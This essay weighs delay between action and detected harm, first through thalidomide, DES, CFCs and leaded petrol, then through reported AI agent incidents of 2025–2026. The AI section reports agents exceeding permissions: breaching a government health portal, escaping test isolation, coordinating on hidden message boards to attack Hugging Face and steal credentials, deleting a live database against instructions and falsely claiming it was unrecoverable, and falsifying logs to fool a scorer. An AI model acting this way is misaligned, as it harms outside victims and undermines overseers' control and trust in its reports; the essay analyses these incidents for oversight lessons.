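Thalidomide damages the embryo if a woman takes it between about the 20th and the 36th day after conception, when the limbs, ears and internal organs are forming. She may not yet know she is pregnant, and the birth is still almost eight months away.

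This short sensitive period also made the pattern hard to see. Most people who took the drug were not in the first weeks of pregnancy, so the harm per packet sold was very low, although the risk to an embryo exposed in those weeks was very high. The injured babies were born one or two at a time in hospitals across the country, and West Germany had no national register of birth defects to bring the cases together.

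The first babies exposed through ordinary sales were born around the middle of 1958, but the drug stayed on the market until late November 1961. The harm took about eight months to appear, and people took more than three years to recognise it. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, telephoned Grünenthal with his suspicion on 15 November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug within two weeks, after a newspaper had reported his findings. Some of the mothers he interviewed had not mentioned the tablets at first because they thought them too harmless to matter.

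Lenz warned that each month of delay in withdrawing thalidomide would mean another 50 to 100 badly malformed children in West Germany. His figure allows a rough estimate of the harm due solely to the lag between exposure and birth. When sales stopped, the children exposed during the previous eight months or so were not yet born. At Lenz's rate there were 400 to 800 of them, and no response after his warning could have helped them. Estimates of the West German total run to several thousand, so most of the harm came from the years when injured babies were already being born and could have been counted.

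Doctors had noticed a different injury earlier. In December 1960 a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, asked in the *British Medical Journal* whether thalidomide was causing the nerve damage he saw in patients who had taken it for a long time. Grünenthal had received hundreds of similar reports by early 1961. If it had stopped selling the drug in response, it would have spared the children exposed later that year, without anyone knowing they had been in danger.

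### The American exception

Florence's letter had more effect in the United States. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA about a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was too thin. The company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, but each request for more data restarted the 60 days. Kelsey kept making requests, and after reading the letter she asked about nerve damage and then whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company still had no satisfactory answer when the warning arrived from West Germany, and it withdrew its application in March 1962.

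Kelsey suspected that a drug that damaged adult nerves might also harm a fetus, and she did not take the lack of evidence as a sign of safety. She did not foresee the malformations.

About 20,000 Americans received the drug anyway, because Richardson-Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials. The FDA found 17 American children with thalidomide injuries, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. The United States had about four times as many births as West Germany, so sales at the West German rate could have injured 200 to 400 children a month.

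Richardson-Merrell's trials were small compared with its planned sales, but they did not reveal the danger. Many of the doctors kept poor records, and no one systematically followed the pregnancies. Kelsey's delay worked like a staged release, with families in other countries as the first stage. If every regulator had simply waited, none would have learned of the harm.

A properly observed first stage could have been very small. The lowest estimates of the risk to an embryo exposed during the sensitive weeks are about 20 per cent. At that rate, doctors who followed 20 such pregnancies to birth would have had almost a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one injured child. They could have followed women who were already taking the drug, since exposing embryos deliberately would have been unethical.

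In Canada, where there was no such delay, Richardson-Merrell began selling thalidomide in April 1961. It stayed on sale until March 1962, more than three months after the West German withdrawal. The drug injured over a hundred Canadian children.

### DES

Chemists in Britain first made DES, a synthetic oestrogen, in 1938. American doctors gave it to pregnant women for about thirty years, believing it prevented miscarriage. The usual estimate is that five to ten million Americans were exposed, counting mothers and children. That comes to very roughly 75,000 to 150,000 pregnancies a year.

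The drug disturbed the development of the reproductive organs before birth. About one exposed daughter in a thousand developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix as a result, typically in her late teens or early twenties. Many more later had trouble conceiving or carrying a child.

In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston published a study of eight young women with this cancer, which doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had. In November the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES in pregnancy. Only about 2 per cent of the whole period of use fell between the study and that instruction. Doctors were prescribing the drug less by then, so probably more than 98 per cent of its use came before the study.

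An ordinary trial would probably have missed the cancer even if it had lasted long enough. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago reported on about 1,600 pregnant women, roughly half of whom had received DES. The treated women would have had about 400 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed all of these daughters for 25 years, the chance of finding at least one case would have been about one in three. For a 99 per cent chance, they would have needed some 4,600 daughters, and therefore more than 9,000 treated pregnancies.

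The Chicago trial did find that DES didn't prevent miscarriages. That result came with almost no delay, and it was reason enough to stop prescribing the drug even before anyone knew about the cancer. A drug with no benefit isn't worth any unknown risk. But many doctors went on prescribing it for another 18 years.

### CFCs

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. This made them safe to use in kitchens and spray cans, but it also meant almost nothing removed them from the air. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone loss over Antarctica also depends on cloud particles that form in the very cold air there, according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency.

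CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that a ban could not bring a quick recovery of the ozone layer. CFC-11 stays there for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100. Fifty years after a release, roughly 37 per cent of the CFC-11 and 61 per cent of the CFC-12 remains.

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted damage to the ozone layer from chemistry rather than observed loss. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The 1974 prediction was right about the cause, but nobody had expected such a large loss over Antarctica. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software flagged them as probable errors.

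Unusually, good records exist of how much CFC-11 and CFC-12 people had made by each date. Industry tables published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate secretariat, give the following totals. The shares are of everything the reporting companies made up to 2000.

| By the end of | CFC-11 and CFC-12 made so far | Share of the total to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973, before the prediction | 6.7 million tonnes | 33% |
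| 1979, around the time the loss began to show | 11.0 million tonnes | 54% |
| 1984, before the discovery of the ozone hole | 14.2 million tonnes | 70% |
| 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol | 16.4 million tonnes | 82% |

These figures leave out producers that didn't report, some of which kept producing CFCs after 2000, so the true shares are probably a little lower. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a table from the industry's research programme, also covers three less common CFCs. With those included, the share made before 1985 is 67 per cent.

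The early shares are much smaller when measured against what the industry would have made without a warning. Production of the two main gases grew by about 13 per cent a year from 1960 to 1974. At that rate, companies would have made about 35 million tonnes by the end of 1987, more than twice what they actually made. Growth would surely have slowed at some point, and a recession in 1975 reduced demand, but the 1974 prediction clearly had some effect. Consumers turned away from spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sales for sprays, open-cell foam and similar uses fell by 43 per cent between 1974 and 1984.

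But other uses grew. More CFC-11 went into insulating foam, and production of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts, more than doubled between 1980 and 1989. By 1987 output of the two main gases was almost back to its 1974 level. The Montreal Protocol then led rich countries to stop nearly all production by the end of 1995.

Even an immediate ban in 1974 would have come too late for most of the gas already made, because 88 per cent of it had escaped. The rest was in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, where people could in principle have recovered it but mostly didn't. In 2000 about 900,000 tonnes of CFC-11 were still trapped in insulating foam, and old products released more than four times as much of the gas that year as the companies produced.

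The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 international assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s. Weather caused the unusually large hole in 2026, and NOAA still expects the layer to recover later this century. Factories still use some of the banned chemicals as ingredients for other products, which the treaty allows. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), leaks from this use could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

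### Leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Petrol stations began selling fuel containing it in 1923. The next year, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey became delirious and died of lead poisoning, and others died at plants elsewhere. These deaths came soon after exposure and led the producer to suspend sales in 1925 while the government investigated.

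At a public conference that May, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the greater danger was slow poisoning of the public by exhaust. He thought the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before people noticed the danger. A government committee then examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over several months. It found no good reason for a ban, but admitted that wider or longer use might have different results and asked for further publicly funded studies, which the government never paid for. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry funded most of the research.

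The committee had done something much like staging, but it stopped too early and looked at the wrong people. Lead doesn't break down. It collects in dust and soil, and the body stores it in bone for decades. Lead harms young children most, and amounts too small to make them obviously ill hold back their brain development. Because a child can be harmed without looking poisoned, researchers can detect the harm only by comparing many children, as Herbert Needleman did in 1979 using the lead levels in their milk teeth.

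By about 1970, American cars were burning more than 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Regulators began to reduce the lead in fuel in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The United States banned leaded road fuel from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Some of the harm was quick to reverse. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in gasoline, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. But lowering the lead in a person's blood does not undo the damage it did in early childhood. Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as children.

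### The four cases side by side

The dates of the warnings and the amounts used before them vary far more than the skill of the people involved.

| Case | Rate of use | Latency | First credible warning | Stop | Use before the warning | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Mass sales without prescription from 1957 | About 8 months | November 1961 (nerve damage: 1960) | November 1961 | About 99% of the time on sale | Deaths, missing or damaged limbs and organs |
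| Thalidomide, United States | 2.5 million trial tablets, no sales | About 8 months | November 1961, from abroad | March 1962 | A small part of planned use | Injuries to 17 known children |
| DES, United States | Roughly 75,000 to 150,000 pregnancies a year | About 20 years for cancer | April 1971 (no benefit: 1953) | November 1971 | About 98% or more | Cancers, infertility |
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 41,000 tonnes in 1950, 812,000 in 1974 | Decades | June 1974 (ozone hole: May 1985) | Treaty in 1987, end of 1995 in rich countries | 33% before 1974, 70% before 1985 | Ozone loss until the 2060s or 2070s |
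| Leaded petrol, United States | Over 200,000 tonnes of lead a year by 1970 | Years | 1925 | Cuts from the 1970s, ban in 1996 | Well under 1% | Harm to children's brains, lead in soil |

### Did people have the warnings and ignore them?

The European Environment Agency (EEA), which advises the European Union, has published two collections of histories like these. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on each hazard dated the early warnings and traced how people responded. An EEA leaflet lists its 14 cases, which include DES and CFCs. The second collection, published under the same title in 2013, added 20 more. The Nature Institute names lead in petrol as one of the second collection's cases in which people had early warnings and took no preventive action.

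In its announcement of the second volume, carried in PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, the EEA says that people suppressed or ignored warning signs in many cases. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* quotes the agency's explanation that some companies hid or ignored evidence to protect short-term profits, and that scientists sometimes played down risks under pressure from vested interests.

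A longer trial won't help people who have already been warned and carry on, and this is a serious objection to blaming hidden harm. The objection is plainly right for leaded petrol, where the slow response did most of the damage. Latency explains why the 1925 committee found nothing, but it doesn't explain why nobody did the studies the committee asked for, or why the fuel stayed on sale for 17 years after Needleman's results.

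It is also largely right about thalidomide, although the delay did not require anyone to ignore a warning about birth defects. No one was counting the affected babies, even though their injuries were visible. The time lag made this worse, because a mother had to connect her child's injuries with a tablet she had taken eight months before. The response took a long time mainly because recognition was slow, since the halt itself took less than two weeks.

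For CFCs, the share of production that latency accounts for depends on whether a prediction counts as a warning. The EEA classes the damage before 1974 as a surprise, because people didn't know there was anything to look for. A government that acted only on visible damage could not have acted much before 1980. Companies had made 54 per cent of the gas by then, so latency accounts for that share. If the 1974 prediction counts as the warning, two thirds of production came after it. But the prediction was new and untested in 1974, and it would be unfair to call all eleven years before the discovery of the ozone hole neglect.

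DES is the strongest case for latency. The cancer could not appear until the daughters grew up, and the FDA acted seven months after the evidence appeared. People ignored the finding that the drug was useless, and doctors in some European countries kept prescribing it for years after 1971. But in the United States, a faster response to the cancer itself would have saved very few people.

So slow responses caused most of the harm in two of the four cases, and a large part of it in a third. This still doesn't support the view that the danger lies in speed, because no one in these cases acted unusually fast. People go on committing themselves while they argue about a warning, just as they do while the harm is hidden. But a slow response needs a different remedy than hidden harm does. The lead committee had a pause in sales and a first set of results, but no one had both the duty to keep looking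 and the power to stop sales again.

### Would more speed have made them worse?

A faster rollout would have injured more people in every case, though not always for the same reason.

If Grünenthal had sold twice as much thalidomide in 1961, about twice as many injured children would still have been unborn when sales stopped. Higher sales in 1958 might have led doctors to discover the harm sooner, because they would have seen more cases together. But according to the formula that combines pace with delay, they would have needed to see just as many injured children to recognise the pattern, and more would have followed during the delay.

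Even a very fast launch of DES could not have brought the first cancers forward by more than a few years, because the exposed girls had to grow up before the cancers appeared. Prescribing it at a tenth of the pace would have exposed roughly a tenth as many daughters in the same thirty years, but it might also have hidden the link for longer. Herbst found the link because several cases of a very rare cancer turned up in one city, and with a tenth as many he might have seen only one.

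CFCs are the clearest case in which pace mattered. The 1974 warning came from research on atmospheric chemistry, which did not depend much on how many spray cans people bought. If the industry had been eleven years ahead of schedule, it would have made 14.2 million tonnes before the warning instead of 6.7 million. If it had grown more slowly, less gas would have been in the air when the warning came. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning of this kind, which depends little on how much a technology is used.

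A slower spread of leaded petrol would also have left less lead in children's blood in any given year. But serious limits came half a century after the first warning, and halving the pace would at best have halved the harm over that time. Acting on Henderson's warning would have prevented nearly all of it.

The response to CFCs came late but still prevented a great deal of harm. Slides by CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The first EEA report estimated that the damage already done would cause some thousands of extra skin cancers over fifty years. The two estimates may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the possible harm was still to come in 1987, even though most of the gas was already in the air.

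### The cases that went well

All these stories are famous because they ended badly. They prove that careful people can do enormous harm slowly. We can't tell from them how often slow feedback is harmless, because nobody writes a history of, for example, a food colouring that might have caused cancer after thirty years but didn't.

The same problem affects the finding that warnings came early. The EEA asked its experts to look for early warnings about things already known to be harmful, but people also warn about harmless things. Imagine a thousand new products, of which five are dangerous. Someone warns about four of those five, and also about 200 of the 995 safe ones. A historian who studies the disasters will find that someone warned about 80 per cent of them, but only about 2 per cent of the warnings a regulator heard at the time were true.

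A chapter in the second EEA volume partly answers this. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were. In most of the others, they found that the risk was real or the question was still open. This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms. But the critics had picked the 88 cases for their own purposes, so a regulator can't use the result to estimate how often a new warning will prove correct.

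The 2013 volume discussed warning signs that mobile phones might cause brain tumours, a reasonable concern because these tumours can take decades to develop. A large review for the World Health Organization, published in 2024, found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer. If regulators around 1990 had allowed only a few thousand phones and waited thirty years to see whether tumours appeared, they would have held back the technology to prevent a harm that, on present evidence, phones don't cause.

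## What incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 show

Several accidents with AI agents show what happens when the agent itself is fast. The thalidomide and leaded petrol disasters can't show this, because the makers of those products worked at a human pace. Developers usually keep a log of what their agents do, so they can often find evidence of harm within seconds if they look. In the most serious cases of 2026, weeks passed before anyone looked or understood what they were seeing.

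### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California), it got into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on e-mails and text messages the Australian government released in November.

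The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. OpenAI's security team searched back through billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

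The agent needed about an hour. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the agency took almost six days to close the portal. At a tenth of the speed, the agent would have needed about ten hours and still finished more than seven weeks before OpenAI documented the breach.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything. The delay still mattered because the flaw stayed open for 88 days, and someone else might have found it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), criticised the company for reporting the breach so late. He said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected it.

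### The attack on Hugging Face

The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July consisted of OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. In an August technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier signs that the isolation wasn't working.

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal store of software packages, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaws and resumed the tests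 on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and by 13 July they had taken passwords and copied four private collections of code without OpenAI knowing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, not knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff connected the attack with their own agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

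Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how quickly the attack grew. An agent posted the first message on a new board on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Activity fell on 12 July partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified.

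The individual steps were slower than these figures suggest. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, as summarised by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is fewer than three a minute on average, whereas Knight Capital's faulty system made about 1,500 trades a second. Some steps were much faster. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a commentary by the security company Anzenna, says that an agent gained administrator control of two groups of servers within one second. Nobody could have intervened during that second, but OpenAI could have ended the test for good on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

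Hugging Face also lost time. Anzenna reports that the company's detection system combined several weak signals into a clear warning but did not mark it as urgent or alert the staff on call. The company hasn't said when the warning came. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a newspaper report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection at about 11 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Hugging Face has since changed its alarms to reach a responder within minutes, including at weekends.

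Speed mattered more on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12.03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems, and took control of more machines. Slower agents would probably have got less far in that time, so the incident follows the pattern of the Knight accident.

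A delay between a mistake and its harm may also have played a part. The model behind most of the attack had been in training when agents were accidentally able to message each other and reach the internet. In July, after OpenAI had blocked the earlier routes, agents based on that model found a new way to do both. If training had taught them to look for such openings, a mistake made in May or June had its worst effect weeks later, but the timing alone doesn't prove that training taught them this.

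Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. A few hundred might have been enough to show within a day that the repairs had failed, if someone was reading their messages.

### Three breaches found in old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

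The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for roughly three months. The company told its testing partner and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package to a public library, which automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. In the third, the model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real.

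An automatic safeguard limited the spread of the software package, and the third model's own judgement ended its attack. Neither depended on Anthropic knowing what was happening. The company's review came too late to stop any of the three attacks, but it let the victims start repairing the damage.

The review is also modest evidence that use reveals harm sooner. One company's disclosure of an accident led another to find its own within three days, much as American regulators learned of thalidomide's dangers from birth defects in West Germany. But Anthropic's months of testing had revealed nothing while nobody checked whether the internet connection was closed.

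### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state.

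The loss was visible immediately and turned out to be reversible. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement and started over from scratch, the loss could have become permanent in practice.

Something similar happened in February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering. A coding agent deleted the system behind his course website, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the backups he could see. Amazon, which hosted the site, found another copy and restored the data about a day later.

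In both cases recovery depended on a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed. A slower agent would have done the same damage, because deleting a database can take a single command. The Meta director's agent, by contrast, was deleting one message after another, so stopping it sooner could save some of her mail. Slowing an agent helps when the harm consists of many small actions, but guarding against a single large one requires a backup or a person's approval beforehand.

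In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, recommends that developers monitor agents more closely when the stakes are higher and when actions are harder to reverse. Under such a rule, an agent that drafts a document needs less supervision than one that can delete the only copy.

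The 2026 breaches show how easily people can misjudge the stakes. Anthropic notes that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. But the agents in these tests were skilled at breaking into computers and worked without the usual safeguards, so a gap in the test's isolation exposed real organisations. These tests should have been monitored most closely, because nobody can undo the copying of a password or file.

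### Where the time went

The table compares the incidents by how long the agents acted, when evidence was available and how long people took to use it. The Hugging Face incident appears twice because the victim and OpenAI had different evidence.

| Case | How long the action took | When evidence was available | When people recognised it | When it stopped | What people could restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
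| Medicare portal | About an hour on 19 June | At once, in OpenAI's records | By 12 August | Agent finished the same day; portal closed 15 September | No known loss of data |
| Hugging Face, seen by the victim | About two and a half days from 11 July | During the attack | Between about 11 and 13 July | About 13 July | Systems and passwords, but not the secrecy of copied code |
| Hugging Face, seen by OpenAI | The same | Alert about the agents on 27 June | 20 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | The same |
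| Anthropic's three incidents | Not published; one package was online for about an hour | At once, from April | 23 and 24 July | Attacks had already ended; tests stopped 23 July | Passwords, but not the secrecy of copied data |
| Replit | One command | At once | Soon afterwards | Already complete | The whole database |
| Grigorev's courses | One command | At once | Soon afterwards | Already complete | The whole database, after about a day |

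In the large breaches, nearly all the delay came from how long people took to respond. In the Medicare case and Anthropic's three incidents, the agents had finished long before anyone examined the evidence, so a moderate change in their speed would have made little difference. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave well before they attacked Hugging Face, but let the tests continue and then restarted them.

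Someone who thinks speed is the danger can reply that agents produce far more records than people can read. OpenAI had to search through billions of runs, and overseers who are that far behind will be slow to notice problems. The number of actions can therefore delay a response even when every action leaves evidence. This is a better argument than the one about how fast an agent completes a single task.

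But Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, so the volume of records was not its main obstacle. Volume also didn't affect OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after responders had linked it to an alert. And computers can help read the records. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reports that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

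A breach can also continue long after someone notices it, because the people who know about it may not be able to repair it. OpenAI could stop its own agents but couldn't close the Medicare portal, which stayed open until Australian staff had read and checked the company's message.

### Fast work with quick feedback

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is an example of rapid work in a more forgiving setting. In 2026, Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The port was 535,496 lines long and took 11 days, which is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully.

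Bun already had a large set of automatic tests, and developers can run such tests on a new version of software to get feedback within minutes or hours on whether it behaves like the old one. If the new version fails, they can go back to the old one. The work was done very quickly, but most of it could still be undone when people got the chance to check it.

Automated tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and reverting to the old version becomes harder once other people rely on the new one. The port is good evidence that fast work can be safe in the respects that tests cover, but it can't show whether fast work also avoids faults that appear later.

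*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for more than two years, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the program. In mid-2025 the company set out to double the number of software changes per engineer. By April 2026 each developer was completing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the policy.

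Vaughan (2026), in a commentary also called *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, reports that the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled and that automatic review overtook human review. The share of changes that developers later withdrew, known as the *revert rate*, stayed about the same. This suggests that rushed work was not producing proportionally many more obvious failures, but with twice as many changes, a steady rate still means about twice as many withdrawn ones.

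The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. If a change opens a security hole in April 2026 and an attacker finds it in 2028, the change counts as a success until then. Developers also often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the first, and those faults aren't counted either. Reviewers with twice as much to read may miss more problems, which could keep the revert rate low while the quality of the code falls.

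Some other evidence suggests the same. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software development. As teams went from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent. These figures don't contradict the flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied, because they come from different companies, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. But they suggest that companies need to count faults that appear in use as well as withdrawn changes.

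### How far the evidence goes

Companies reported most of these incidents themselves, and they had reasons to present their conduct favourably. The Hugging Face attack was investigated independently, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the events that matter most here, which are the warnings in May and June and the decision to let the test continue.

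The investigators also found that agents had falsified some entries about their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. All these cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the harm in these incidents was discovered quickly because the records were mostly accurate. If agents learned to falsify them more thoroughly, harm that developers can now find in an afternoon might stay hidden until a victim noticed it.

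There are too few cases to estimate how often agents cause accidents or what share of those accidents people catch. The victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the breaches, so similar breaches have probably gone unreported at companies that never searched their records.

The incidents recorded so far don't include harms that take years to appear. If an AI agent gave a hospital slightly wrong advice in 2025 and the patients fell ill a decade later, no list drawn up in 2026 could include the case. Slow responses may be prominent in these incidents partly because slower harms have not yet come to light.

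## Whether a more capable agent can foresee harm it cannot yet observe

If an AI agent could work out in an afternoon that a new drug would cause cancer twenty years later, nobody would have to wait twenty years to find out, and the agent could act quickly without committing anyone to a hidden harm. If it couldn't, it would face the same delay as the doctors who prescribed DES, however fast it thought.

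### Working out harm in advance

Scientists have predicted harm before anyone could observe it, as Molina and Rowland did when they warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. A better chemist might have made the prediction sooner, but not by reasoning alone. Molina and Rowland relied on James Lovelock's recent discovery that the gases were building up in the air, and on laboratory measurements of how chlorine reacts with ozone. Even with this evidence, they didn't foresee the ozone hole.

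Computers can simulate some processes faster than they happen. A weather centre, for example, calculates the next ten days in a few hours. But small errors in the starting measurements grow, which limits how far ahead better measurements can extend the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Slowly changing quantities, such as the total amount of CFCs in the air, are much easier to forecast than next month's storms. A capable agent might therefore foresee some distant harms better than some near ones.

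Another way to shorten the wait is to measure something that changes early. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts years ahead how soon an untreated infection will turn into AIDS, so researchers can judge a drug within months. But early markers can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them died more often. Researchers then tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs had caused deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. A cleverer doctor might have suspected this danger, but only a trial that counted deaths could confirm it.

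An agent may not need to predict a harm if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses an action that people can undo. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which don't last long in the air. An engineer comparing them with the unreactive CFCs could have seen that a mistake with CFCs would be much harder to reverse, without suspecting anything about ozone. Collingridge advised choosing reversible options, and a more capable agent should be better at this because it can think of more alternatives. But the older gases fatally poisoned people when they leaked, so the engineer would have had to accept those deaths to avoid a danger that nobody could identify.

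### The right animal for thalidomide

Animal tests seem the obvious way to have foreseen the thalidomide disaster. In 1962, a few months after the drug was withdrawn, G. F. Somers of Distillers, which had sold it in Britain, gave large doses to pregnant rabbits. Their young had deformed limbs much like those of children exposed to the drug in the womb. Other researchers later produced similar injuries in monkeys.

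Before the disaster, though, a company that wanted to test thalidomide in pregnancy would most likely have used rats or mice, the usual laboratory animals. Rats and mice given the drug may have smaller litters, but their young rarely show the limb defects. A careful company could have run the ordinary test, found no deformed limbs and sold the drug with more confidence than before.

Scientists began to understand the difference in 2010, when a Japanese team found that thalidomide attaches to a protein called cereblon. The rodent form of the protein is slightly different, which helps explain why the drug doesn't cause the same birth defects in rats and mice. A superhuman biologist in 1957 could not have read about this, because nobody had discovered the protein yet.

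The biologist could still have noticed that the evidence was missing. Doctors already knew that aminopterin, a leukaemia drug, could deform a fetus. An agent that took this seriously might have tested thalidomide on five or six species because it didn't know which resembled humans. Rabbits are pregnant for about a month, so testing on them would have revealed the harm sooner and without injuring people. Regulators now usually ask for tests in both a rodent and a rabbit, largely because of thalidomide. Greater ability would have helped mainly by suggesting a better experiment, and the agent would still have had to wait about a month for the result.

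### Learning by failing

The online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (juggins, 2025) gives two reasons to expect errors from even a very capable agent: agents learn new skills by failing at them, and more capable agents attempt harder tasks.

The first reason is weaker where an agent can fail harmlessly. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. It made all its mistakes in a simulation that followed the rules of chess exactly. Nobody can simulate a human embryo or a school that exactly. An agent that practises in an approximate simulation learns to do well there, but may fail wherever the simulation differs from the world.

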